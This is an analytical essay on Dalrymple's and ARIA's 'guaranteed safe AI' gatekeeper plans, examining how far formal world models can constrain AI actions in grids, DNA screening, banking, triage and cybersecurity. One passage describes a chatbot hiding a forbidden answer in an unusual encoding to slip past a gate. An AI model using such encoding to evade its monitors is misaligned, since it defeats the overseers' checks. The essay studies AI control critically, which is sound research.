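The Open Agency Architecture, Dalrymple's 2022 plan, assumed that formal models could cover much more. It relied on a *Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis*, which holds that people can build a simulation so accurate that an AI that behaves properly in it will also behave properly in the real world. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, compare the intended model to a combination of Google Earth and two video games, one set in a city and the other about space flight. AI systems close to human level would write most of it from the scientific literature, perhaps by reviewing two million papers, and people would check it line by line. Dalrymple thought the project would be one of the most significant in the history of science but would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

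The plan did not require modelling all of physics, because an AI that had to prove its actions safe would avoid risky physics experiments. Modellers would start at quantum chemistry and work upwards. Kolly and Segerie admit that it was unclear how much of the living world and human civilisation the simulation would need. A commenter with quantum chemistry experience thought that even the starting point was far from feasible, since simulating the motion of atoms in a cube one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores. Conservative bounds would avoid some of that computation, but bounds loose enough to compute may be too loose to permit any useful action.

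Another reader asked whether the model would include economics and politics. One of the post's authors replied with what he called a very simplified and probably wrong picture of Dalrymple's view. In that picture, the model would describe physics and chemistry in detail and society coarsely, without simulating millions of people, because its main job would be to stop the AI from physically hurting anyone. Dalrymple gives the example of a person who knows nothing about music but can still protect an audience's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. A gatekeeper could guarantee and enforce that limit at a concert, which is a social event, without modeling why people attend.

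This weakens the premise that most of social and economic life lies outside the limit. If the promise is only about bodies, volumes or temperatures, a gatekeeper can work almost anywhere that people can measure those things. The premise still seems right for a promise that the evening will do the audience good. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, wants more than physical bounds. In a comment on self-driving cars, he calls for formal models at every level of the system, including the social level.

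### What happens outside the model

The premise that nobody will install a gatekeeper where the model is inadequate depends on what the gatekeeper does with actions it cannot assess. A fail-open gatekeeper lets them through, so the claim that gatekeepers stay narrow by themselves holds in those cases. A fail-closed gatekeeper blocks every action its model does not cover, so it blocks more when the model is poorer.

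RSS illustrates how quickly a veto can grow. One of its rules for pedestrians, as the post's author quotes it, assumes that the car may speed up for a short reaction time before it brakes, and requires it to stop at least 50 cm away. With speed $v$, reaction time $\rho$, acceleration $a$ and braking rate $b$, the required distance is

$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b} + 0.5 \text{ m}.$$

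Suppose that $\rho$ is half a second, $a$ is 2 m/s² and $b$ is 5 m/s². At 36 km/h, the car needs about 18 m to stop. If a gate has no model of pedestrians and has to assume that someone on the pavement could appear in the car's path 3 m ahead, it would let the car drive at only about 8 km/h.

A commenter on the post expected this dilemma, arguing that such a gate will either restrict the car so much that it cannot drive well or permit actions that nobody can prove safe. RSS avoids making the car too slow by assuming that pedestrians behave reasonably, so its proof does not cover those who don't.

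The same choice arises with text. Another commenter pointed out that a chatbot might hide a forbidden answer in an unusual encoding, so a gate would have to understand every code the chatbot could use. The post's author replied that the gate could reject anything it finds unintelligible or not clearly safe. That would stop the hidden answer, but also a harmless letter in a language the gate cannot read. The gate would then control conversation without a model of it, and Ammann calls conversation unsuitable for the method.

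### Screening viruses

Ammann's own proposal for screening DNA shows that a supporter may want a gatekeeper even if its model is coarse. She replies to Dickson that a guarantee about viruses does not require simulating a body. To show that a virus cannot infect people, scientists would check whether any protein it makes could interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. Each check would involve only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. With invented figures of 10 viral proteins and 3,000 kinds of human surface protein, there would be 30,000 pairs to check. That is a large task, but far smaller than simulating 36 trillion cells for years.

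She grants that the test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. Many of these use a modified virus to carry a gene into the patient's cells, so the virus must enter cells for the therapy to work. The model can be used to show that a virus enters cells, but not that it then helps the patient.

In Ammann's fuller plan, the screening would flag every DNA fragment with significant potential to help something enter a cell. This would also catch useful drugs, so scientists would search for antibodies that neutralise each flagged protein. Machines would block a fragment only if no such antibody could be found. Hospitals could produce the antibodies when needed, and a monitoring network would look for the flagged proteins in the environment. Ammann says this is too hard for current technology.

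The fuller plan would narrow the refusals, but it depends on further science. The screening may also miss some dangers. Dickson notes that a sequence inserted directly into a human cell's DNA with a gene-editing tool could do harm without having to get past the cell membrane by itself. A gate that only tests for cell entry would therefore be too strict for some therapies and too lenient for some weapons.

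The plan that Hatfield-Dodds ridiculed may have been simpler than he supposed. Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal with Tegmark, replied that they wanted a biosafety board, not a machine, to list the permitted sequences. The gatekeeper would only make sure that the synthesis machine produced nothing else. The formal model would then contain no biology, because the board would already have judged which sequences are safe.

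This kind of gate could work in any domain where people can list the permitted actions, even if they understand the domain poorly. For example, a chatbot could send only approved sentences. It would be bad at conversation, but a bank might accept it for customer enquiries. So gatekeepers can still be used in a domain that is impossible to model, though they will be crude.

Whether anyone installs a crude gatekeeper depends partly on who suffers from its refusals. A taxi firm whose gatekeeper limits its cars to 8 km/h will lose its passengers and probably remove the gatekeeper. On the related matter of competition, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. But an agency that screens DNA does not suffer when a patient has to wait for a gene therapy, and people would blame it for an epidemic, so it has a reason to accept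 a coarse model and block whatever is in doubt.

The law can have the same effect. In a separate talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, and he compared this to the rules for selling medicines. Under such a law, a developer with no adequate model would have to stay out of the market or find something that regulators accepted as a bound. The premise that nobody will install a gatekeeper that relies on an inadequate model may hold where the installer bears the losses, but it looks weak where a regulator or an insurer decides.

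### Many narrow gatekeepers

Ammann accepts that each gatekeeper may be narrow, but she thinks the *workflow* for producing them could still apply in many areas. Her examples include verified computer chips, software without exploitable bugs, power grids, water supplies, transport and DNA screening. Engineers would reuse the same modelling tools, and a world model made for one AI system could serve the next. If each new gatekeeper costs less than the last, there could be many of them.

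But separate guarantees do not automatically combine into one large guarantee. Suppose that the tank's engineers guarantee only that the tank will not overflow, and that its backup drain carries 300 litres a minute into a sewer whose pumps have their own gatekeeper. The sewer's model assumes that at most 200 litres a minute can come in from the tank. Both proofs are correct, but when the backup drain opens, the sewer floods a basement.

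Engineers can handle this with *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which each component has a specification of what it guarantees and what that guarantee assumes about its surroundings. In the example, the tank's specification would have to guarantee that it releases no more than the sewer's specification assumes. If the tank's guarantee also relies on the sewer's, the argument could become circular. One way to avoid this is to make each guarantee about the next minute depend only on what the other component has done up to now.

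The number of possible connections also grows quickly as gatekeepers are added. A hundred gatekeepers form 4,950 pairs. In most pairs the gatekeepers will not affect each other, but someone has to find the pairs in which they do. The chance of error also grows. If each of the hundred models has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong this year, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%.

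A few narrow gatekeepers could also reach further than their number suggests. Verified hardware is Ammann's best example, because almost every other high-assurance system would run on it. A gatekeeper on computer chips would need a model only of the chips, but it could affect most businesses and schools, since they depend on computers. If the chips ran only certified programs, a school's software would need a certificate even though nobody had modelled a school. The certificate might show that the program does not leak pupils' records, or that the timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once. Those guarantees would be useful, but they would not cover whether pupils learn.

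## Why human behaviour strains a formal model

A proof that pupils will learn would need a theory of how pupils learn, and most guarantees about loans, wages or medical advice would also depend on how people behave. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists have long struggled with this, and their work helps to show where a model of people is likely to go wrong.

### Responses to the rule itself

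By the early 1970s, economists were advising governments with large statistical models fitted to past data. In simplified form, such a model is

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, e_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy in period $t$, $x_t$ is what the government does, $e_t$ is a random shock, and $\theta$ is a list of numbers that summarise how people spend, invest and set prices. To compare two policies, an economist would put each one in as $x$ and keep $\theta$ the same.

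The economist Robert Lucas (1976) objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that $\theta$ would not stay the same. Its numbers describe people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do next. A new policy changes those expectations, and so changes $\theta$. Lucas therefore wrote it as $\theta(\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ describes the rule the government follows.

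One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. Suppose a machine costs £100 and, using his rates, loses 15% of its value each year while money costs 14% a year. A firm that buys the machine gives up £114 by the end of the year and owns something worth £85, so the year costs it £29. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price of new machines to £90 and the value of the used one to £76.50, so the year costs £26.10, a saving of £2.90. But if the credit will end after this year, the used machine will still be worth £85, because new ones will cost £100 again. The year then costs £17.60, a saving of £11.40.

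The temporary credit therefore gives firms about four times as much reason to buy now as a permanent one. For a credit that is usually off for five years and on for one, Lucas calculated that the effect was about 4.5 times as large as a permanent credit's, because firms also hold back while they wait for it. For a credit that constantly comes and goes, he calculated about 7 times. He thought a better account of delays would lower the 4.5 somewhat, but economists who treated every credit as permanent would still have been far off.

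A gatekeeper's world model has the same weakness, because it predicts only from the current state and the action. The factories and the £10 credit may be identical in two different years, yet firms will buy more machines in the year when they expect the credit to end. A modeller can fix this by including the firms' expectations in the state, but expectations are hard to measure, and firms may have reasons to hide them.

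Lucas granted that the models forecast the near future well, partly because forecasters kept refitting the equations, but he denied that this success showed anything about what would happen under a different policy. By the same reasoning, a gatekeeper's model might match ten years of records and then fail when the gatekeeper starts making decisions, because people made the recorded choices without a gatekeeper.

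Lucas did see some hope of forecasting people's responses if the government follows a fixed rule that they understand. He concluded that policy makers who want such forecasts must tell citizens their plans. Gatekeepers can meet this condition better than officials who improvise, since an agency can publish a specification and keep to it. But people who understand a rule can also work around it. A loan applicant who learns that the bank counts open credit lines can close a few before applying.

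### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that thinks an applicant is risky will charge more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. They write $\theta$ for a predictive model's settings, $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its error on a case $z$, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that arises when an institution acts on the model's predictions. A model with settings $\theta_{PS}$ is *performatively stable* if

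$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})} \, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

No other settings would give a smaller average error on the cases that using the model produces, and retraining on them would return the same settings.

Suppose 4% of borrowers would default if the bank predicted no defaults, and each percentage point in the predicted rate adds half a point to the real one. If the bank predicts 4%, then 6% default. It retrains its model and predicts 6%, but 7% default. It then predicts 7%, and 7.5% default. With further retraining, the predicted and real rates both approach 8%, where they agree.

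Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the distribution of cases can move when the settings change by one unit, $\beta$ limits how abruptly the slope of the error function can change, and $\gamma$ is the least amount by which that function curves upwards. For the bank, if the error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2 and the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$, which means that each point of prediction must move the real default rate by less than a point. If each point moved it by 1.2 points instead of half a point, the bank's predictions would go from 4% to 8.8% to 14.6% and keep climbing.

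Retraining may never settle if even one of the theorem's assumptions fails. In one example from the paper, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained model flips between 0 and 1 forever. A traffic app's predictions could flip in much the same way if every driver followed them, because drivers would avoid a road with a predicted jam and crowd onto one predicted to be clear.

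A stable model can also be bad for the people it describes. In the invented example, the bank's prediction of 8% is exactly right, but twice as many people default as would have if it had predicted no defaults. A runtime monitor would find no fault, because the observations agree with the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives the example of a student who studies less, and gets a lower grade, after being predicted to do badly. It also includes a mathematical case in which methods that look for stable points settle on the available settings that produce the worst outcomes.

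Using the theorem requires knowing how strongly people react. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that performative prediction assumes a certain smoothness in how people's data shift, while other models of strategic behaviour start from what people want. The theorem also assumes that a model produces the same reaction whenever an institution uses it. Borrowers who have learned how the bank's scoring works may break this assumption. According to *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), retraining converges better if it also uses data from earlier rounds, which helps if those rounds still describe how people react.

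### Knowledge that stays with the person on the spot

A central model may also leave out facts that people already know. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that an economy depends on countless facts about particular times and places, which no single person knows in full. His examples include the shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers and the estate agent who knows which opportunities are open this week. Such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", he wrote, because statisticians must group items that differ in place and quality. For example, a database may record 40 tonnes of apples when the storekeeper knows that half of them will rot by Friday. The political scientist James C. Scott later made local knowledge central to his criticism of state planning.

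Hayek was arguing against planners who wanted to find the best use of everything, but a gatekeeper may have a much smaller task. To prove that a ship will not be overloaded, it needs the weight of the cargo and the ship's limit, not the merchant's reasons for wanting the space. Hayek's argument therefore has little force against a narrow physical specification, but it has more if the harm itself depends on local facts. For example, a care home's records may show that a resident has refused lunch, while the nurse knows that he always does so on the anniversary of his wife's death. A gatekeeper that requires a call to the doctor after every missed meal would require one that day too.

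A gatekeeper could read prices, which were Hayek's own solution, and so benefit from knowledge that nobody had sent to it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users economise, although most of them never learn why. Hayek stressed that the cause of the shortage does not matter to them, but it can matter a great deal to a safety specification. The price of bread may rise because the harvest failed or because a trader is hoarding flour, and a gatekeeper enforcing a rule against hoarding could not tell which from the price alone.

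### Harm, reasonableness and the case nobody foresaw

Even a modeller who knew every fact would have to write down what counts as harm. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is not clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this the *open texture* of rules, meaning that general words have clear cases and doubtful ones. He argued that lawmakers cannot settle all the doubtful cases beforehand because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in situations they never imagined. For some conduct they therefore require only "reasonable" care and let courts judge what that meant after something has happened, whereas a gatekeeper has to reach its verdict before the action.

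Philosophers have also struggled to define harm, and one of them, Ben Bradley, proposed giving up the notion. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a formal definition that handles many of the known puzzles. It uses a *causal model*, which is a set of variables with equations that show how some affect others. It also gives each outcome a *utility*, a number for how good it is for the person, and sets a *default utility* $d$ as the benchmark. An action $x$ with outcome $o$ harms the person if both of these hold:

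- the outcome is worse than the default, $u(o) < d$;
- there is an alternative action $x'$ such that doing $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than some better outcome $o'$.

Whether an act counts as harm depends largely on the default. Suppose Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no reason to expect them, so the default is "no clubs" and Batman has not harmed him. If Robin is his caddy and has received new clubs every season, the default is that he gets them, and Batman has harmed him by keeping them. Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The causal structure is the same in all these cases.

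Whether a formal model counts an action as harm also depends on which alternatives it includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that meets a stationary car on a motorway and steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob, the driver. The manufacturer's model has only two actions, hitting the fence and doing nothing. Doing nothing would have injured Bob more severely, so the manufacturer can argue that it harmed him justifiably. Bob says the car should have alerted him and that he could have steered clear. Adding "alert the driver" as a third action gives what the paper calls *strict harm*, because the alternative would not have been worse for him. Beckers and colleagues do not claim to settle the dispute. They think a formal model helps by showing exactly where the two sides disagree, and they consider it a strength of their definition that people can choose different defaults.

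That is a good argument for using the definition in a courtroom or a public debate, but a verifier needs one default and one list of actions before it can check anything. A manufacturer that writes the model can leave out the action Bob would have wanted. Hart's doubtful cases still arise, but now in the choice of $d$ and of the variables.

Two definitions of harm can give opposite verdicts on the same facts. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm relative to a default action, here giving no treatment. By that definition the first treatment harms nobody and the second harms 10%. *Quantifying Harm*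 instead compares each treatment with every alternative. By this definition the first treatment harms 16%, because 20% die under it and the second would have cured 80% of those people, if its effects are independent of the first's. The second harms 20%. A gatekeeper with the specification "harm at most 5% of patients" would therefore allow the first treatment under the default-action definition and block it under the other.

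Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. The water tank's specification had the same fault, because the controller met it by never opening the valve.

Adding up harm across a population also ignores how that harm is distributed. A policy that harms 1,000 random people out of 100,000 seems different from one that harms 1,000 people who all belong to one poor minority, although the total is the same. The proposed remedy is to add a penalty if some group suffers much more than average, but the model has to list the protected groups in advance. The penalty could therefore miss harm to an unlisted group, such as the residents of a mixed, middle-class neighbourhood ruined by a new motorway.

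### Adding people up

Defenders have two main replies. The first is that a model can often describe people in aggregate. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* excludes problems where individual actions do not average out, so the practical question is how to tell when they do.

If 100,000 households each draw 1 kW of electricity on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kW, and their demands are independent, the total has a mean of 100 MW and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100{,}000} \times 1$ kW, or about 0.3 MW. Nobody can predict when a particular family will boil a kettle, but the total varies little. A gatekeeper could certify a network with a capacity of 110 MW, since an overload would require demand more than 30 standard deviations above the mean.

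Now suppose that every pair of households has a correlation $\rho$ of just 0.01. With $N$ households and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ for each, the variance of the total is

$$N\sigma^2\,[1 + (N-1)\rho],$$

and here the bracket is about 1,001. The standard deviation rises to about 10 MW. The capacity of 110 MW is then only one standard deviation above the mean, and if the total roughly follows a bell curve, the load will exceed it about 16% of the time. The same certificate would now be badly wrong.

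Such a small correlation is hard to see by comparing households, because it would take roughly 40,000 independent readings from two homes to tell a correlation of 0.01 from none. Engineers who meter the whole network would quickly notice it in the total load, provided that it already exists. But a gatekeeper can create a new one. Suppose it sends out a message that power is cheap on half of all evenings, chosen at random, and 10,000 homes respond by switching on a 2 kW heater. This adds 20 MW on those evenings and nothing on the others, so the response alone gives the load a standard deviation of 10 MW. The gatekeeper has a record of when it sent each message, so it can allow for the extra load if it also has an accurate figure for how many homes will respond. But that number may change as people get used to the messages, and records from before the first message don't contain it.

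Hayek rejected the appeal to large numbers. He thought an economy has too few elements for random changes to cancel out, and that totals stay steady because people keep adjusting, "by B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver". The household figures suggest he was too sweeping, since 100,000 independent kettles do average out, but he seems right about supply. If a bakery closes for a day, the one across the road bakes more, and the town's total barely changes. A gatekeeper that relied on this steady total but allowed each bakery only its usual quantity of flour would block the adjustment that keeps the total steady.

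### Simulated people

Modellers can also try to simulate individual people with AI agents and observe how they behave as a group. In *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, Mökander and Schroeder (2024) imagine a state that uses AI to adjust taxes to reduce inequality. They build partly on Zheng and colleagues (2022), who had AI agents play both the workers and the tax planner in a simulated economy. Mökander and Schroeder conclude that such a tax system is possible, but their thought experiment does not measure how real taxpayers would respond. They also note that controlled policy experiments are difficult to conduct.

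Two facts in the paper suggest that taxpayers' response would be hard to simulate. The paper cites research, including data from Sweden and the United States, which finds that people obey laws and trust institutions more where the rules are clear and consistently applied. Simulated taxpayers fitted to one country might therefore be inaccurate for the other. The AI in the paper's scenario would also learn from large-scale policy experiments in real time. Lucas's argument applies fully here, because taxpayers who expect next year's rates to change will behave differently from those who do not. Publishing the AI's rule for changing the rates would help if people could understand it.

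The credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues shows how a model can be only partly validated. They used real data on borrowers, including their incomes and credit lines, but assumed how applicants would react. In the model, each applicant alters features such as the number of open credit lines, with a penalty that rises with the square of the change, and cannot alter others, such as age. Perdomo and colleagues also assumed that these changes don't affect who defaults. The simulation is a fair test of their theorem, but it is not evidence that real applicants behave this way, which a gatekeeper's auditors would need.

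### Bounds wide enough for anyone

The second reply is to use a sound overapproximation, which allows for whatever people might do. Sometimes this weakens the guarantee very little. A gatekeeper for a lift can assume that passengers may press any buttons in any order and still prove that the lift never moves with its doors open. For the households, the resulting bound would be too loose to be useful. If the wiring limits each home to 15 kW, the model must allow for every home drawing its maximum at once, a total of 1,500 MW, which is fifteen times the average.

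A bank shows the price more fully. Suppose 100,000 customers have £1,000 each on deposit, and the specification is that the bank can always pay anyone who asks for their money. The cash it must keep depends on what its model lets the customers do in a month:

| What the model allows | Cash the bank must hold | Left to lend from £100m of deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Each customer withdraws everything with a 5% chance, independently | about £5.5m | £94.5m |
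| Up to 30% of deposits leave | £30m | £70m |
| Everybody may withdraw at any moment | £100m | nothing |

In the first row, the bank expects to pay out £5m with a standard deviation of about £69,000, so £5.5m is ample. But customers do not act independently in a *bank run*. They withdraw their money because they see others doing so and fear that the bank will run out. A small rumour can then have an enormous effect, and Perdomo and colleagues' theorem assumes that such jumps do not happen. The gatekeeper could even start a run by blocking new loans whenever cash is short, because worried customers may rush to withdraw if the news gets out.

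The last row is sound because it allows for a run at any time, but under it the bank can only store the deposits. The middle row permits useful lending, but the 30% figure is a judgement about how frightened customers behave, and a run that took 40% would prove it wrong.

Stating the specification as a probability still requires that judgement. Suppose the bank must be able to pay with a probability of at least 99.9% each month. If nobody knows the odds of a run, the verifier has to assume the worst and the bank still cannot lend. If experts put the probability of a run at no more than one in 2,000 a month, the verifier can count every run as a failure and still approve loans on the terms of the first row. The guarantee is then only as reliable as their estimate, which they have to base on past banks whose customers faced different rules.

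A regulator who wanted both lending and proof could require a weaker guarantee, for instance that no new loan leaves the bank's cash below 10% of its deposits. To check this, the gatekeeper would need the bank's accounts but no model of its customers. It would allow £90m of loans. If a fifth of the customers then asked for their money, the bank could pay only half of them, even though every certificate would still be valid.

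## How the range of intended domains changed from 2024 to 2026

ARIA, the British agency that funds the Safeguarded AI programme, accepted weaker guarantees as it widened the list of domains it hopes to model. The list grew in some places and shrank in others. If people could never extend the limit on what can be formally modelled, one would expect the list to shrink as researchers learned what they could not model. The list is only modest evidence that the limit can be extended, because a funding plan records what people want to attempt, not whether anyone can build a sound model of it.

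### The 2024 list

Dalrymple designed the programme to challenge the claim that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. He wanted a tool that experts without mathematical training could use to model their own systems. His examples were power grids, epidemics and research and development plans.

His list of possible applications included electricity, phone networks, supply chains, medical devices, robots working around people, clinical trials, infectious disease, the weather, R&D planning and "complex business processes". The last phrase could cover anything from ordering factory parts to handling bank complaints. Within the programme's lifetime, he promised only a demonstration "in at least one narrow domain".

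He also expected gatekeepers to be useful for commercial activities where reliability matters, a category he thought excluded entertainment, media, advertising and sales. This boundary depends on whether an activity needs a guarantee, not on whether it can be modeled. A child-protection service, for example, needs reliability far more than an advertising agency does, but that need does not make families easier to model.

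### Models that feed into each other

Dalrymple wanted models of different domains to connect. A lockdown changes electricity demand, so an epidemic model should pass its results to a model of the grid.

Suppose the homes in a town draw 40 MW at noon on a working day and would draw 70 MW if all the workers stayed at home. If a share $s$ of the workers stays at home, the homes draw $40 + 30s$ MW. The substation that supplies them can carry 60 MW, which is enough as long as $s$ is at most two thirds. The epidemic model predicts that at most half of the workers will stay at home, so the gatekeeper calculates a load of at most 55 MW and certifies the substation. Then a frightening news report keeps 80% of the workers at home, the homes draw 64 MW, and the substation overloads.

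The grid model is correct, but the bound it takes from the epidemic model is false. The engineers could guard against this by allowing $s$ to take any value from 0 to 1, but they would then have to plan for 70 MW, and the gatekeeper would not certify the substation. Connecting models therefore lets gatekeepers cover more of the world, but a guarantee about the grid may then depend on a guess about how people behave when frightened.

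### The change of plan in November 2025

ARIA had planned to give £18m to a single organisation to develop the programme's machine learning, with applications due by 1 October 2025, but it cancelled the award. In an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary models would soon have many of the skills he had wanted to fund anyway.

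ARIA put more effort into the toolkit for writing models and checking proofs. Dalrymple had wanted to aim it only at the control of physical systems, but he now also wanted it to serve software, hardware, "auditable multi-agent systems" (groups of AI agents whose work people can inspect) and "more informal knowledge".

He did not explain what informal knowledge would include, but he said the toolkit's wider purpose was "assurance and auditability", and auditing requires less than proof. A tool can record that a nurse reported a patient's confusion and that a doctor changed the dose because of it, so anyone can trace the decision. But the record does not prove that the new dose is safe, so a gatekeeper could not use it to approve the next dose.

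His first planned demonstration was narrower than the examples of 2024. He proposed a formally verified firewall to protect connections between sites such as power stations and waterworks. These connections once ran over dedicated wires and now run over the internet. He chose information technology partly because results come faster there, and he expected AI to change society sooner than he had previously thought.

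### Scope as something to extend

By May 2026, Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple had become the programme's technical adviser. In her version of the programme thesis, Ammann describes progress along two axes. *Scale* is how close verified products get to real use, and *scope* is the range of systems that people can formally model and verify. She thinks research can extend the scope, but admits that it is hard to forecast how far.

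| Area | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, telecommunications, transport, supply chains | listed | listed |
| Software and computer chips | not listed as applications | listed, with cybersecurity first |
| Epidemics, climate, clinical trials, R&D planning | listed | listed, mostly as modelling to inform decisions |
| Healthcare delivery and triage | not listed | listed |
| Construction scheduling | not listed | listed |
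| Macroeconomic modelling | not listed | listed, without certified autonomy |
| "Complex business processes" | listed | absent |

The missing phrase probably matters little, since triage and construction scheduling are also complex business processes. The new entries are more informative. Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, involves frightened people, hurried staff and judgements that nobody can fully write down.

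A gatekeeper could still prove some useful things about a clinic. Suppose the clinic has three doctors, no consultation lasts more than 20 minutes, and urgent patients always go next. An urgent patient with at most two others ahead will wait no more than 20 minutes, because each doctor will have finished their current consultation by then. This proof requires a model of the queue but not of illness. It does not protect a patient whom the nurse wrongly judged non-urgent, and that misjudgment is probably the failure patients fear most.

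The steps that Ammann gives for extending scope are mathematical. They run from discrete to continuous states, from deterministic models to ones with uncertain probabilities, and from software alone to software that depends on hardware, physical processes and trained neural networks. The state space would only have to be *σ-compact*, meaning that a countable number of compact pieces cover it (for lists of numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded). Every space of finite lists of real numbers qualifies, because

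$$\mathbb{R}^n = \bigcup_{k=1}^{\infty} \{x : \lVert x \rVert \le k\}.$$

The level and inflow of a water tank meet this requirement, and so do a family's income, debt and hours of sleep. But being able to describe the family in the language is not enough to know how debt affects sleep. Someone could write a well-formed but false model in which every extra £100 of debt reduces sleep by exactly ten minutes a night.

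The programme's research on theory has the same limit. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects that should together help to "soundly over approximate a wide range of application domains". Their titles mostly concern logic, probability and category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine. Such work can provide a language for models that no existing language can express. It helps much less where a domain lacks settled understanding or its regularities change once a gatekeeper uses them, and these are the main obstacles to modelling social life.

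### From correctness to consistency

Ammann's thesis treats scientific modelling differently from the control of machines. For climate, epidemics, ecology and the economy, she wants models that people can audit and combine more easily, and "the goal is not certified autonomy". She suggests that, because the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain, researchers may have to move the target of verification "from correctness to consistency".

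The thesis does not define "consistent" or "correct", but the words can naturally be read in a logical sense. A set of statements is *consistent* if they could all be true together, and *correct* if they are all true of the actual world. Correctness is the stronger condition, since consistent statements may be false.

Suppose a government wants to know what an extra £10bn of public spending will do to national output. By definition, output is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. Three economists assume that investment and exports stay the same:

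| | Change in government spending | Change in consumption | Claimed change in output | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist A | +£10bn | −£5bn | +£5bn | yes |
| Economist B | +£10bn | +£5bn | +£15bn | yes |
| Economist C | +£10bn | +£5bn | +£10bn | no |

A consistency check shows that C's figures do not add up. It cannot be used to choose between A and B, because they differ on how households will respond, and the definition of output does not determine that.

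Suppose a gatekeeper may approve the spending only if output will rise by at least £8bn. The plan meets this rule under B's model but not under A's. If the gatekeeper required the plan to pass under both models, as it does with a credal set, it would block the plan. If the rule required a rise of only £4bn, the plan would pass under both models but could still fall short. For example, output would rise by only £2bn if households actually cut their consumption by £8bn. A guarantee requires the truth to lie within the set of models, and consistency does not establish that.

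Moving from correctness to consistency therefore gives up what a gatekeeper needs to approve an action. Smith argued that even a proof of correctness relates an action only to a model. People who use such a proof, however, have to vouch that the model covers the world, and a consistency check does not require this. Consistency checks are still useful for finding mistakes, for instance when one ministry's epidemic model assumes 5,000 hospital beds and another's assumes 3,000. But a minister may read "verified" on a forecast and think the forecast is true.

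The 2026 thesis partly supports the natural-limit claim. Ammann envisions formal modelling spreading to the economy, but does not propose that a gatekeeper should let an AI run the economy.

### Cybersecurity first

ARIA chose cybersecurity for the first large set of applications under the new plan. In its cybersecurity call of May 2026, it says that an attacker succeeds by driving a system into a state its designers did not intend. If engineers can specify everything the system may do, and prove that it does nothing else, the attacker cannot reach such a state. ARIA calls the set of openings for such attacks "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable", which is true of few domains.

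It achieves this partly by definition, because ARIA confines the claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks made by sending bits through wires. This excludes tricking people into revealing passwords, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers, and physical leaks such as a chip's power use. By the estimates ARIA cites, pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost.

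One of ARIA's example projects shows where the boundary lies. It concerns the software that decides which devices may join a private network and what each can reach. The proof would show that only authorised devices can connect, even after someone changes the access policy or withdraws a permission. But the proof assumes that identities are issued correctly, so if a clerk gives an impostor a valid identity, the software will admit the impostor and the proof will still hold.

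This choice narrows the programme for now. One reason ARIA gives is that AI has made attacks easier. Its call cites Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Ammann also presents a narrow focus as a choice, arguing in a talk abstract that "strategic narrowness" may be the key to safe and transformative AI. ARIA's stated reasons have little to do with failed models in other domains, so the retreat from grids and clinical trials is weak evidence that people cannot model them.

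The programme also became less politically ambitious. In 2024, Dalrymple thought that rival developers could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, provided they believed that the research would take less than 15 years and would meanwhile earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could. He put beliefs at the time at about 30 years and 3%. Ammann now writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, and she aims instead to make society more resilient.

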